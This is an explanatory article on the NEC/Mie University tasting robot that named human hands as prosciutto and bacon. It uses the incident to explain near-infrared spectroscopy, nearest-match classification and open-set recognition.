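# The Wine-Tasting Robot That Called a Hand Ham: Sensing Machines and Inputs Outside Their Training

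## The tasting robot that called a hand ham

A machine that recognises objects usually has a sensor and a classifier. The sensor measures some physical property of the object, such as its weight or the light it absorbs. The classifier is a program that uses those measurements to assign the object to one of a set of named classes. Engineers build it from training data, which consists of measurements of objects whose names they already know. The machine is then used on objects that nobody measured in advance. Most of these are similar enough to the training examples for the classifier to name them correctly. Some are not, and a few don't belong to any of its classes.

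In 2006 a small Japanese robot built to identify food and wine was given an object of this last kind. It called a reporter's hand prosciutto and a cameraman's hand bacon. Nobody was harmed, and the websites that picked up the story treated it as a joke. The case is useful because the robot was simple enough for an outsider to trace the error from the sensor to the spoken answer, and anyone can see that the answer was wrong without training in chemistry.

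### From food to wine

Mie University and NEC System Technologies, part of the Japanese electronics group NEC, developed the robot together. They used the body of PaPeRo, NEC's existing talking household robot, which BeverageDaily's *Tasting robot could be next generation quality and safety tool* (2006) describes as a doll 60 cm tall with a swivelling head and a mouth that lit up. Two of the developers, Kameoka and Hashimoto, recall in *Effective Application of ICT in Food and Agricultural Sector* (2015) that the team made arms to fit PaPeRo and gave it an infrared sensor to act as a tongue. The sensor was in the left arm. When a user held food against it, the arm shone infrared light on the food, and a few seconds later the robot spoke its findings.

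From the light, the software estimated how much sugar, fat and other major components the food contained and, in a separate calculation, chose a name for it. To make the naming possible, the developers had recorded the spectra of various foods. A spectrum is the amount of light a sample absorbs or reflects at each wavelength. They stored each spectrum with the food's name in what Kameoka and Hashimoto call a dictionary, and the software compared each new spectrum with the stored ones. The dictionary was therefore the robot's training data, and the names in it were its classes.

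The public first saw the robot at Expo 2005, the world's fair in Aichi, in an exhibition of prototype robots. *Personal Robot with a Sense of Taste* (Hashimoto, Shimazu and colleagues, 2008) records that Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization supported the work. New Atlas' *Food Tasting Robot* (2005), a report from the fair, said the robot could identify a type of food, and sometimes the brand, provided its database held that food. In NEC's tests it distinguished Edam from Gouda and Camembert, and a baguette from a croissant, without anyone opening the packet. A year later, New Atlas' *The wine-tasting robot* (2006) listed ham and bacon among the foods it had been able to identify since 2005.

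One of the two names the robot gave to a human hand appears on a published list of its foods. The other, prosciutto, nearly does, since it is a dry-cured ham. The lists in the press don't name types of ham, but the robot could hardly have said the word unless somebody had stored it.

In July 2006 the developers showed a new version of the robot at a hotel in Japan, where it named the brand of a wine, gave a short tasting note and recommended food to go with it. Wine was harder to identify than cheese or bread because the spectra of different wines differ far less than those of different foods. The team therefore used a sensor that covered a wider band of infrared light, and a procedure that looked for the point at which the wines' spectra differed most. The new sensor was larger, had to touch the wine and had to be cleaned before each tasting. Time magazine described the robot as aiming its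 beam at a bottle, but in Hewett's *Infrared sommelier robot helps choose wine* (2006) Yukie Endo of NEC System Technologies, who was in a better position to know, explains that the user pours the wine onto the sensor.

The robot's list of wines was short. Guinness World Records' *First robot sommelier* credits it with "a few dozen varieties", while 6abc's *Is it Malbec or Merlot?* (2008) puts the number at about two dozen and reports that the robot described them in a childlike voice, with words such as "buttery". Engadget's *NEC's winebot detects fraudulent bottles* gives a figure of 30, but this seems to refer to a different NEC machine, a box that tested five-millilitre samples.

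The robot was first built to identify food and recognise its ingredients, according to The Engineer's *Danger Will Robinson, that Merlot is corked!* Its developers agree, and Hashimoto and colleagues call the wine robot a "functionally enhanced version" of the food taster. Reports from before the wine version existed confirm this order. Kobayashi, Shimazu and colleagues (2005), in *Optical-tongue robot*, describe a machine that tastes food and drink before serving a guest, checks the guest's medical profile and gives dietary advice. Engadget's *NEC's tasting robot gives culinary advice* (2005) already uses the name "Health/Food Advice Robot", which The Register gives to a machine unveiled in 2006. Some accounts reverse the order, including The Register's *Humans taste of bacon, says gourmet robot*, the best-known report of the incident, which describes a robot designed primarily for fine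 wines that could also deal with cheese and meats. Kameoka and Hashimoto, writing nine years afterwards, date the food robot to July 2006, the month of the wine demonstration, which is probably a slip of memory.

The order helps explain the mistake. A machine with only wines in its dictionary could not have identified the reporter's hand as ham, and might have identified it as a Merlot instead.

### Two hands and a headline

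According to The Register, NEC was demonstrating the robot to a reporter and a photographer from the Associated Press when it identified the reporter's hand as prosciutto and the photographer as bacon. Miller's *Meet the Robo Wine Snob*, a short item in Popular Science, mentions only the reporter and the prosciutto, and places the event at the robot's unveiling. Engadget's *NEC foodbot reveals dark secret* reports both identifications, places them at "a recent press meetup", and credits the website Collision Detection for the story.

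These three accounts are probably not independent. None of the writers claims to have been in the room, and their most likely shared source is what the Associated Press pair reported about their own hands. The story is still credible, since the two journalists were the test objects. Both The Register and Miller identify the machine as the robot sommelier, which, according to 6abc, could also analyse meats, cheeses and breads. Neither specifies which sensor read the hands. The 2005 food robot's sensor could examine a solid object through its wrapping, whereas the larger wine sensor was designed for liquid placed on its surface, so a hand would have been a more unusual input for the wine sensor.

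The Register's headline, "Humans taste of bacon", overstates the result. At most, one infrared reading of one man's hand resembled the robot's stored reading for bacon more than any other in its dictionary. The headline generalises this to all humans and leaves out the prosciutto, which is what the robot called one of the only two people it examined. "Taste" is the least justified word. NEC warned in a press release, quoted by BeverageDaily, that the robot's tasting was "not the same as that of a human" and compared it to the way aircraft designers had imitated birds. Hideo Shimazu, one of the project's leaders, later told 6abc that a human sommelier draws on taste, smell and the feel of the wine on the tongue, whereas "the robot lacks many senses." Engadget's headline repeats the exaggeration, but the text below it says, more accurately, that the robot "mistook" the two people for meat.

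It is unclear why the robot gave the two hands different names. The men's skin may have differed, one of them may have pressed harder against the sensor, or the readings may have varied so much that the robot would have called the same hand ham on one reading and bacon on the next. A few repeated readings would have separated these possibilities. There is no record of a controlled test on human hands or of a spectrum from either hand, so nobody can say how often the robot would have made the mistake or how closely the hands matched ham or bacon.

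The record also lacks a confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that many classifiers attach to an answer. The software may have calculated something similar internally. Calling the robot "confident" about the hand can therefore mean only that it gave a name and, as far as anyone reported, no warning that the match was poor.

Whether the robot could have declined to name the hand depends on whether it had a rejection limit, a degree of unlikeness beyond which some classifiers don't name a sample. Shimazu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2007) write in the abstract of *Tasting Robot with an Optical Tongue* that the robot examines food or drink and gives its name and ingredients, but they mention no such limit there. Kameoka and Hashimoto don't mention one either when they describe the naming procedure. NEC's designers come closest to addressing the question in a statement quoted by BeverageDaily.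 They explained that the robot compares a new food's spectrum with those in its catalogue and determines which are comparable. That sounds like a search for the nearest entry, with no provision for cases where no entry is close.

One source, *NEC's Health and Food Advice Robot* (Ang, 2006), points the other way. This student's blog post, which relies on other websites, describes the robot as identifying foods in its database and "remembering" those that are not. This may mean that the machine could tell when a food was new to it, or equally that the owner could add foods by hand. The post has too little detail to settle which. A handful of short descriptions that don't mention a rejection limit also don't prove that the developers left one out. The incident shows only that if the robot had a working rejection limit, it was loose enough to accept two human hands.

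### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Strictly speaking, almost every input a classifier receives in use is new to it. A rasher from a packet opened this morning will differ a little in fat, salt and thickness from the one whose spectrum the developers stored, so its reading will differ too. This is a new example of a known class, and developers collect their examples so that the classifier can handle such variation.

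The bacon might come hot from the pan, lie under a thicker wrapping than any the developers tried, or reach a sensor still greasy from the cheese before it. Bacon is still one of the classes the machine knows, but the conditions of use now differ from those of training, which is called a distribution shift. The wine robot had an everyday version of this problem. Its sensor needed cleaning for every tasting, presumably because traces of the last wine would mix into the reading of the next. The spectra of wines are so similar that a little contamination could make the robot mistake one wine for another. Because the correct name is still among those the machine can give, a cleaner sensor or more varied training examples can help it find that name.

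The hand is an unlisted object, meaning that it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Its correct name was not in the dictionary, so a better sensor or a better comparison could not have produced it. The robot labelled the hand "bacon" and "prosciutto", and any other name in the dictionary would also have been wrong. The developers could have stored spectra of hands under the name "hand", but that would not have covered sleeves, tabletops or dogs. The alternative is to build a machine that can decline to give a name, which is a different engineering task from building one that chooses well among names.

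The hand is also an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input that the process behind the training data would never, or almost never, produce. Here, people at NEC and Mie University presented foods to a sensor and wrote down what they were. They could have done this for years without recording a human hand.

The two terms often apply to the same object, but they do not mean the same thing. Bacon charred to carbon belongs to a listed class, yet its spectrum may be unlike any that the developers would have collected. A cheese that they happened not to catalogue is unlisted, but it could easily have been bought with the Edam and the Gouda, and its spectrum may resemble theirs. That cheese is out-of-distribution if the sampling process is described as "the foods on this list" but not if it is described as "foods from a Japanese supermarket", whereas a hand is out-of-distribution under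 either description.

Distribution shift describes a change in the whole setting, not a single object such as one hand on the sensor. An example is moving the robot from a laboratory, where staff present it with food, to a press event, where visitors present it with whatever they like. This move makes unlisted objects much more common.

The robot's errors on unlisted wines may deserve more worry than its comic error on a hand. The world market has thousands of wines, as 6abc points out, and the robot knew a few dozen. For anyone who used it as a sommelier, the usual unlisted object would have been an ordinary bottle of wine. If the robot misidentified that bottle as a similar wine and added a vintage and a remark about butteriness, most drinkers would have had no reason to doubt it. The journalists caught the error with the hands because they already knew the right answer.

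Alan Gelperin, a neuroscientist at the Monell Chemical Senses Center in Philadelphia, told 6abc that electronic tongues and noses work well when a manufacturer knows what its product should taste like and wants to check that it has stayed the same. The production line there limits what can reach the sensor. BeverageDaily saw a use for the robot's technology in quality and safety checks on packaged food before it leaves the plant. Quality checks fit Gelperin's description, but safety checks are harder because a contaminant may be something nobody thought to put in the dictionary.

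## What the infrared sensor measures and why flesh resembles pork

The robot's sensor recorded how much infrared light an object absorbed at each wavelength. Talmadge identifies it as a spectrometer in *A robot with taste*, the Associated Press report on the machine. The software worked out an object's composition from the light the object reflected. The sensor did not record the object's shape or whether it was alive, so a hand and a slice of ham could give similar readings if they contained similar substances in similar proportions.

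### From lamp to spectrum

Infrared light has a longer wavelength than visible light. The near-infrared runs from about 800 to 2,500 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the mid-infrared from there to about 25,000. A typical near-infrared spectrometer has a lamp, a device that separates the light into wavelengths, a detector and a computer that processes the detector's signal, according to *Recent Advances in Spectroscopy and Imaging Techniques for Nondestructive Detection*, a review of methods for inspecting meat.

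The missing light has gone into molecular vibrations. A chemical bond behaves somewhat like a spring joining two weights, and it vibrates at a frequency that depends on the bond's stiffness and the atoms' masses. Only certain vibrational energies are possible, and physicists number them v = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Most molecules are at v = 0. Kameoka and Hashimoto explain that a molecule can rise to v = 1 by absorbing infrared light, which is called the fundamental absorption. For the bonds in food, this mostly happens in the mid-infrared. A jump straight from v = 0 to v = 2 or v = 3, called an overtone, takes roughly two or three times as much energy, so it requires light of a shorter wavelength, often in the near-infrared. Such jumps are unlikely, so near-infrared absorption is weak.

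Chemists express the loss of light as absorbance:

A = log₁₀(I₀/I)

Here I₀ is the intensity of the light entering the sample and I is the intensity of the light leaving it. The absorbance is 1 if a tenth of the light gets through and 2 if a hundredth does. For light reflected from a solid, the usual substitute is log₁₀(1/R), where R is the fraction reflected. A plot of absorbance against wavelength is the sample's spectrum.

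The Beer–Lambert law, A = εcl, relates absorbance (A) to composition, where ε is how strongly a substance absorbs at the chosen wavelength, c is its concentration and l is the distance the light travels through the sample. The law holds because each thin layer removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If one millimetre of a liquid lets half the light through, two millimetres let a quarter through, and the absorbance doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. When a sample contains several substances, their absorbances add up. Software calibrated on samples with known amounts of sugar or fat can then calculate the amounts in a new sample from its spectrum.

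This works well for a clear liquid, where the light goes straight through and only absorption weakens it. In flesh, cells and fibres constantly deflect, or scatter, the light. Setchfield, Gorman and colleagues (2023) reviewed measurements on human skin in *Relevance and utility of the in-vivo and ex-vivo optical properties*. They put the rate at about ten deflections per millimetre and report that scattering in skin is 100 to 1,000 times stronger than absorption at visible and near-infrared wavelengths. The light that returns to the detector has taken a zigzag path of unknown length, and some of the light that never returns was scattered away rather than absorbed. Oshina and Spigulis (2021), in *Beer–Lambert law for optical tissue diagnostics*, warn that such effects can lead to wrong results in living tissue.

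Researchers who measure the brain with near-infrared light use a modified law, which *The fNIRS glossary project* sets out. In natural logarithms it amounts to

ln(I₀/I) = DPF · μₐ · r + G

where r is the distance between the lamp and the detector, DPF is the factor by which scattering lengthens the light's path, μₐ is the strength of absorption and G is the loss from scattering. Nobody can separate these quantities with a single reading. Brain researchers avoid the problem by measuring the same tissue twice and subtracting, which cancels G as long as the scattering has not changed. The tasting robot had to compare a new object with a food that someone had measured months earlier, so G did not cancel. Its readings depended on texture, and probably on how firmly the user pressed the object against the sensor, as well as on composition.

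### Water, fat and protein

Much of the near-infrared absorption of food comes from bonds between hydrogen and a heavier atom. Each type of bond absorbs in several bands, or ranges of wavelength. The water bands below are for skin and come from *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Oedema Quantification* (Castro-Montano, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2025). The fat bands come from Setchfield and colleagues. The protein bands correspond to the frequencies listed in *Prediction of fatty acid composition in intact and minced fat*, a study of twelve European pig breeds.

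| Component | Vibrating bond | Main near-infrared bands (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | O–H | 970, 1,200, 1,450, 1,900 |
| Fat | C–H | 1,210, 1,730, 1,760 |
| Protein | N–H | 1,190, 1,510, 1,690, 2,265 |

All three components absorb near 1,200 nanometres. Their bands are also broad and overlap, so an analyst needs statistics to separate them. A component has to be plentiful to show up. The protein bands were not evident in the pig fat, probably because fat contains so little protein.

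Water, protein and fat account for most of the near-infrared spectrum of meat. *Prediction of meat spectral patterns based on optical properties and concentrations* compares meat samples containing 80.6% and 2.5% fat with pure water, protein and fat, and the peaks of the meat lie close to those of the pure substances. The species of animal affects the spectrum much less. In *The Feasibility of Two Handheld Spectrometers for Meat Speciation*, the researchers could see only small differences between the average spectra of lamb, beef, chicken and pork, and had to use statistical methods to look for more.

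Human flesh is made of the same materials. Skin is about 65% water and 9% fat, according to Setchfield and colleagues, and its deeper layer consists largely of protein fibres such as collagen. Castro-Montano and colleagues experimented on pig skin because it scatters and absorbs light much as human skin does. Blood would hardly help an infrared sensor working beyond 1,000 nanometres distinguish a living hand from ham. Haemoglobin, the pigment that makes blood red, absorbs mainly visible light, and at those longer wavelengths it absorbs less than water and fat do.

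Wine poses the opposite problem, because the robot had to distinguish samples that really are almost the same. A typical wine is mostly water with about 12% alcohol, and small amounts of acids, sugars and other compounds distinguish one bottle from another. By the Beer–Lambert law, a small difference in concentration produces a small difference in absorbance, which a longer light path can enlarge. *Development of a comprehensive quality evaluation method for wine* (Hashimoto, 2022) describes later research by one of the robot's developers, which detected slight differences between brands by sending light through 240 centimetres of the vapour above the wine. Wine also changes chemically after someone opens the bottle, and Talmadge reports that the robot then had more trouble identifying it.

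### What each sensor would have measured

The robot's original sensor, for food, appears to have used only near-infrared light, since NEC extended the range into the mid-infrared for wine. Near-infrared light is only weakly absorbed, so it can pass through a thin packet, enter the food and return with enough intensity to measure. It also enters skin. Setchfield and colleagues note that medical scanners using 1,300-nanometre light can form images about half a millimetre into the dermis, the second layer of skin.

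Mid-infrared light produces a more detailed spectrum, but water absorbs it so strongly that very little would return from inside a moist sample. The usual solution is attenuated total reflection, in which light reflects off the inner surface of a crystal that touches the sample. At the point of reflection, the light's field typically extends one or two thousandths of a millimetre into the sample, which absorbs part of the light. Hashimoto used this method in his later work on wine. The reports on the robot do not name it, but they describe a mid-infrared sensor that had to touch the wine, which is consistent with this method.

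If the food sensor read the two hands, its light passed through the outer skin and returned from living tissue containing water, collagen and some fat, so a resemblance to pork would be unsurprising. A contact sensor working in the mid-infrared would have reached only the dead cells at the surface, along with any sweat, skin oil or residue from the previous sample. Its readings would have depended much more on the state of the skin that day and could easily have differed between the two men.

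Talmadge describes objects held against the arm and a reflected beam, which sounds more like the food sensor, but he attributes the wine tasting to the same arm. The Engineer reported that the wine sensor's range ran from the near- to the mid-infrared, so a single instrument may have recorded both kinds of light.

### Pig and human tissue compared

No published study compares a hand with ham. The closest is probably *Near-Infrared Spectral Similarity between Ex Vivo Porcine and In Vivo Human Tissue* (de Vries, Alic and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether tissue from dead pigs could supply training data for a surgical light probe. Such a probe might help surgeons find nerves hidden in fat, which they sometimes injure. Its classifier needs many labelled spectra, which are hard to collect during operations.

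The researchers took 44 samples from the shoulders of seven pigs and pressed a fibre-optic probe gently against 124 points on nerves and 151 on fat, which gave 1,375 spectra. For comparison, they had 55 spectra, 32 of nerve and 23 of fat, recorded from 24 patients during thyroid and wrist operations. All the spectra covered 350 to 1,830 nanometres, from the edge of the ultraviolet through visible light into the near-infrared.

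The pig and human curves had very similar shapes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the shape correlation was above 0.9 for 99% of the fat spectra and 99.5% of the nerve spectra. But even quite different curves can score above 0.9, because the formula does not subtract each curve's average before comparing them. For example, a flat spectrum and one that climbs steadily to five times its starting value would score 0.93.

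Pig and human tissue clearly differed in how much light they reflected. De Vries and colleagues measured the typical gap between a pig curve and a human curve as a share of the pig curve's range from lowest to highest point. The gap was a tenth or less for only 0.5% of the fat curves and 1.5% of the nerve curves. Pig tissue reflected more light than human tissue below 600 nanometres and above 1,350, and less in between. The researchers attribute the difference below 600 nanometres to blood, because the pig samples contained almost no oxygenated haemoglobin. An infrared food sensor would not have recorded that difference, because those wavelengths are visible light.

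The team then trained classifiers on the pig spectra to distinguish nerve from fat. The best reached 83.5% accuracy in cross-validation, a check on pig spectra held back from training. On the human spectra the best accuracy was about 60%, barely above the 58% that a program would have scored by answering "nerve" every time, because 32 of the 55 human spectra came from nerves. Earlier classifiers trained on human spectra had reached 100%, so human nerve and fat can be told apart by their spectra. Pig and human tissue can therefore have spectra with a similar overall shape but differ in the details a classifier needs to identify the tissue.

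Part of the difference in magnitude would have helped a machine tell people from pork, but engineers have good reason to remove such differences, because brightness also varies with the angle and distance of the probe. Castro-Montano and colleagues measured one spot on a piece of pig skin with two different probe attachments. The two spectra had nearly the same shape, with a correlation of 0.98, but one had to be scaled by a factor of 0.30 to best match the other. Software that compared uncorrected spectra might fail to recognise a food it had already measured.

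The correction can also erase a real difference. Suppose that a hand reflects 60%, 40% and 20% of the light at three wavelengths, and a slice of ham reflects 30%, 20% and 10%. The hand is twice as bright. If the software divides each reading by the total for its object, both become one half, one third and one sixth, and no later step can separate them. De Vries and colleagues used a different correction before choosing features for their classifiers. They rescaled each feature of the spectra separately for pigs and for people, so that both groups had an average of zero. This suited their aim of using pig data to stand in for human data, but it removed any overall difference between the species. Fat also generally reflected more light than nerve in the pigs but less in the patients, and the rescaling could not fix that mismatch. A classifier that learned from pigs to treat the brighter tissue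 as fat would tend to misclassify human tissue.

It is unknown whether the tasting robot corrected for brightness. The pig study is also an imperfect comparison because it tested exposed fat and nerve, not intact skin and cured meat, and freezing and thawing may have altered its samples. Curing also changes pork by drying it and adding salt. The evidence makes "prosciutto" an understandable answer to a reading from a human hand, but it cannot establish why the robot gave that answer.

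### Composition and taste

The label "ham" does not indicate how the hand would have tasted. NEC's press release said that human taste comes from cells on the tongue that respond to sweetness, sourness, saltiness, bitterness and "tastiness". BeverageDaily reported that the robot only analysed a food's components, which people do not do when they eat.

Composition is sometimes a good guide to taste. According to Talmadge, the robot correctly identified one of three identical-looking ripe apples as sweet and the other two as slightly sour. This was a favourable case, because apples contain plenty of sugar and sugar absorbs infrared light. Aroma is harder, because people can smell compounds at concentrations too low to noticeably change the spectrum of the whole food.

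Later researchers tried to close this gap by fitting spectra to the judgements of human tasters. Hashimoto combined infrared readings of wine and its vapour in a formula that accounted for 83% of the variation in tasters' scores. Adding the wine's colour in the glass raised the figure to 91%, though he does not report a test on wines left out of the fitting. Ikehata (2023), of Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization, describes a near-infrared meter trained on tasters' scores for tomatoes in *おいしさ分析* ("Analysis of Deliciousness"). On test data, the meter accounted for 48% of the variation in scores for sour smell and only 21% for the green smell of tomato leaves.

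Salt is an even clearer example of what a spectrum can miss. It gives prosciutto much of its taste, but dissolved salt has no bonds that absorb near-infrared light. A near-infrared sensor can detect it only through the slight changes it causes in how water absorbs that light.

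## Why matching against a fixed list always gives a name

A spectrum is a row of numbers, which the robot's software had to turn into the word "prosciutto". According to Kameoka and Hashimoto, it did so independently of its estimate of the food's components.

To estimate amounts, the developers had first measured how each component's absorption changed with its concentration, which gave them a calibration curve. Suppose sugar solutions of 5%, 10% and 15% have absorbances of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 at some wavelength. The points lie on a straight line, so a new sample with an absorbance of 0.50 contains 12.5% sugar, provided nothing else in it absorbs at that wavelength. But the line gives a figure for every absorbance, whatever caused it. Many plastics are chains of carbon and hydrogen, and their C–H bonds absorb at much the same wavelengths as those of fat, so a calibration curve for fat could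 give a high fat reading for a plastic cup.

The estimated amounts could have served as a check on the name the software found in its dictionary. For example, a match to lean ham with an estimated fat content of 40% would have indicated an error. Kameoka and Hashimoto mention no such check, and the word "independently" suggests there wasn't one, although they also write that the robot judged the type of food from its characteristic components.

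Both results then went to the robot's body, which, according to Hashimoto and colleagues, used stored knowledge about food and health to advise the user. A wrong name could therefore lead to wrong advice. After mistaking the reporter's hand for ham, for example, the robot could have advised the reporter on whether ham was good for their health.

### The nearest match

The developers' accounts don't name the pattern-recognition technique. The simplest one that fits their description is the nearest match:

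choose the k that minimises d(x, sₖ)

Here x is the new spectrum, sₖ is the stored spectrum of food number k, and d measures how far apart two spectra are. A common choice for d is the straight-line distance, which the program computes by subtracting the two spectra wavelength by wavelength, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

In an invented example of the rule, the robot estimates only the shares of water and fat instead of taking a full spectrum, and its dictionary holds four foods. A visitor presents a hand, which gives the readings (0.65, 0.15), and then a plastic cup, which gives (0.00, 0.60).

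| Stored food | Water, fat | Distance from the hand | Distance from the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Bacon | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Camembert | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Baguette | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The hand differs from ham by 0.05 in each reading, so the distance between them is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.07. That is the smallest number in the hand's column, so the program labels the hand "ham". The smallest number in the cup's column is 0.43, the distance to bacon, so the program labels the cup "bacon". The cup is six times as far from bacon as the hand is from ham, and twice as far from bacon as Camembert is, but the program picks the smallest distance no matter how large it is.

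The rule picks the food with the smallest distance, and any finite list of distances has a smallest member. The rule therefore returns a name for every possible reading, including one from an empty sensor or a broken lamp. Its only outputs are the numbers 1 to 4, each of which stands for a food. Turning the distances into softmax scores would not help, because the scores would only divide a total of 1 among the same four foods. An answer of "none of these" requires a second rule, such as a limit on the distance.

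The rule in effect divides all possible readings into four regions, one for each food, with borders halfway between neighbours. The hand's reading falls in the ham region, near the border with Camembert. If its fat value rose from 0.15 to 0.22, perhaps because of hand cream, the program would call the hand Camembert. This is one way two men's hands could have received different names at the same demonstration.

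Adding entries to the dictionary changes which inputs get which names, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developers add prosciutto at (0.60, 0.17). The hand is now only 0.05 from the nearest entry, and the robot calls it "prosciutto" instead of "ham". The new answer is more specific but still wrong, and it may sound more expert to a listener.

### What the wine method could discard

According to The Engineer, the later robot concentrated on the point where the spectra of similar wines differed most, which the software found automatically, to tell them apart. This is sensible for choosing between known wines, because a wavelength that they all absorb equally can't help separate them and only adds measurement noise to the comparison.

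A wavelength that doesn't help tell the stored wines apart may still reveal that a sample isn't wine. Suppose the sensor reads three wavelengths, and the middle one responds to alcohol. Two stored wines of equal strength read (0.80, 0.30, 0.52) and (0.80, 0.30, 0.48). They differ only at the third wavelength, so the program keeps only that reading. Grape juice placed on the sensor reads (0.80, 0.10, 0.51). The program compares only the 0.51, which is 0.01 from the first wine's reading, and names that wine. On all three readings, the juice would have been 0.20 from that wine, five times as far as the two wines are from each other. The middle reading would have shown that the alcohol was missing, but the program had dropped it because it was the same for every stored wine.

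Real wines vary in strength, and the published descriptions do not specify whether the robot ignored the rest of the spectrum or gave it less weight. But the same risk arises whenever developers choose measurements for how well they separate the listed classes, without considering what separates those classes from everything else. The resulting system can easily detect fine differences between items on the list and still make gross errors on anything outside it. The Associated Press story, as printed in The Spokesman-Review, quotes a remark about how subtle a variation the robot could detect, and a few lines later reports that it identified a hand as prosciutto.

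### Closed sets, open sets and the space between

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that almost all computer vision experiments had tested closed-set recognition, in which every class in the test is already known from training. The nearest-match program could get a perfect score on such a test. In open-set recognition, the test can also include classes that were not in the training data, and the program must be able to label an input as unknown. A closed-set classifier can't do this, however well it performs on its listed classes, because it must always answer with one of them.

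Scheirer and colleagues proposed a formula for how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the program has to identify. If the same four foods are used for training, testing and as targets, the square root is 1 and the openness is 0%. Adding the hand and the cup to the test raises the openness to about 11%. For a sommelier robot that knows 30 wines and works in a country that sells 3,000, it is 86%. The formula depends only on the number of classes, so adding a rare wine to the test raises the openness as much as adding the country's most popular one.

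Scheirer and colleagues also gave a mathematical account of what a closed-set classifier gets wrong. Their example is a program that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary with the dogs on one side and the frogs and birds on the other. It labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it can label a raccoon a dog. They call the region far from all training examples open space, and argue that without data nearby there is no good reason to prefer any label there.

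The open space risk of a recognition function f is the share of its territory that consists of open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the program assigns the input to the class and 0 where it doesn't. O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains the open space and the class's training examples. The top of the fraction measures how much of O the program assigns to the class, and the bottom measures how much of S it does.

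For the four foods, S can be all the readings in which water and fat together make up no more than the whole sample. Suppose open space begins 0.10 from the nearest stored food, and any food name counts as a claim to recognise the object. The nearest-match rule gives a food name to every reading in S, and about 76% of S is open space, so the risk is 0.76. If open space begins at 0.05, the risk is 0.94. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly describes traditional classifiers as dividing the entire space of possible measurements among the known classes, so that any unknown sample falls inside one of them.

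A program could eliminate almost all of its open space risk by accepting only exact copies of its stored spectra, but it would then reject new samples of bacon. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define the task as balancing two quantities by minimising R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_O is the open space risk, R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the program labels an input a dog only if it falls between the two, rather than anywhere on one side of the first.

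The four-food example also shows a limit of open space risk. The cup is 0.43 from the nearest food, deep in open space. The hand is only 0.07 away, so if the border is at 0.10, even a program with no open space risk would still call it ham. Open space risk describes inputs that are unlike anything in the dictionary, but the sensor's reading of the hand may have been too similar to an entry already there. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as one possibility among several, and it gives equal weight to regions of equal size, whether or not anything in the world ever produces a reading there.

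Adding a class called "other" and filling it with examples of things that aren't food is not enough, Boult and colleagues conclude in *Learning and the Unknown*. If the developers in the four-food example store the hand's reading under "other", the program rejects that hand. But the cup is 0.79 from the new entry and 0.43 from bacon, so the program still labels it bacon. A slice of ham that reads (0.66, 0.14) is closer to the hand than to the stored ham, so the program labels it "other". Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper on why collecting such examples never ends: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way."

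Neural networks usually face the same forced choice as systems that match against stored spectra. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values that developers tune on training data. When used as a classifier, it usually has one output for each class and gives the name of the class with the largest output. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* attributes some of the absurd answers of such networks to this closed-set design, and the survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) gives the same explanation for their frequent errors on classes that nobody anticipated in training.

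### New objects made of familiar materials

Two experiments with a household robot show how well matching against a fixed list can work and what a high score does not measure. Both used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and a handheld spectrometer that reads near-infrared light from 740 to 1,070 nanometres. The aim was for the robot to identify an object's material before handling it, so that it would not put metal in a microwave oven.

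Erickson, Luskey and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of Household Materials via Spectroscopy*, trained a neural network on 100 spectra from each of 50 flat objects, ten each of metal, plastic, wood, paper and fabric. When they tested the network on further spectra from the same objects, it was right 99.9% of the time. They then trained it on 49 objects, tested it on the fiftieth, and repeated this until every object had been left out once. Accuracy fell to 79.1%. Finally, a PR2 robot held the spectrometer to 25 everyday objects, such as bowls, cups and garments, and took ten readings of each. The network named the right material in 81.6% of these readings, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

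The gap between 99.9% and about 80% reflects the difference between recognising a familiar object and recognising the material of a new one. Spectra from one object are so alike that the network could do well on the first test by learning to recognise each of the 50 objects. When it misclassified a new object, it often misclassified all 100 of that object's spectra. A second reading can catch an error caused by an unsteady hand or a flickering lamp, but here it would usually have repeated the mistake.

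The researchers also tried a second spectrometer, which worked mostly in visible light. Its accuracy on left-out objects was 68.7% under controlled conditions. Accuracy fell to 34.8% when the PR2 used it on everyday objects, an example of distribution shift caused largely by room light leaking into the readings.

Two years later, in *Multimodal Material Classification for Robots using Spectroscopy and High Resolution Texture Imaging* (Erickson, Xing and colleagues, 2020), the group added ceramic, foam and glass to the list and gave the robot a close-up camera as well as the near-infrared spectrometer. The PR2 collected data from 144 objects, and the researchers held back 40 of them for testing, five for each material. On these, the network reached 80.0% accuracy using both sensors, 77.2% using the spectrum alone and 69.6% using the picture alone, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

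Adding a second sensor can make recognition better or worse. In a test that left out one object at a time, the network with only the spectrum recognised a grey cotton shirt as fabric in 2.4% of readings, and adding a picture raised this to 99.7%. With the spectrum alone, the network also identified a cardboard tissue box as paper every time. But the printing on the box resembled the labels on plastic containers, and with the picture added the network was right less than half the time.

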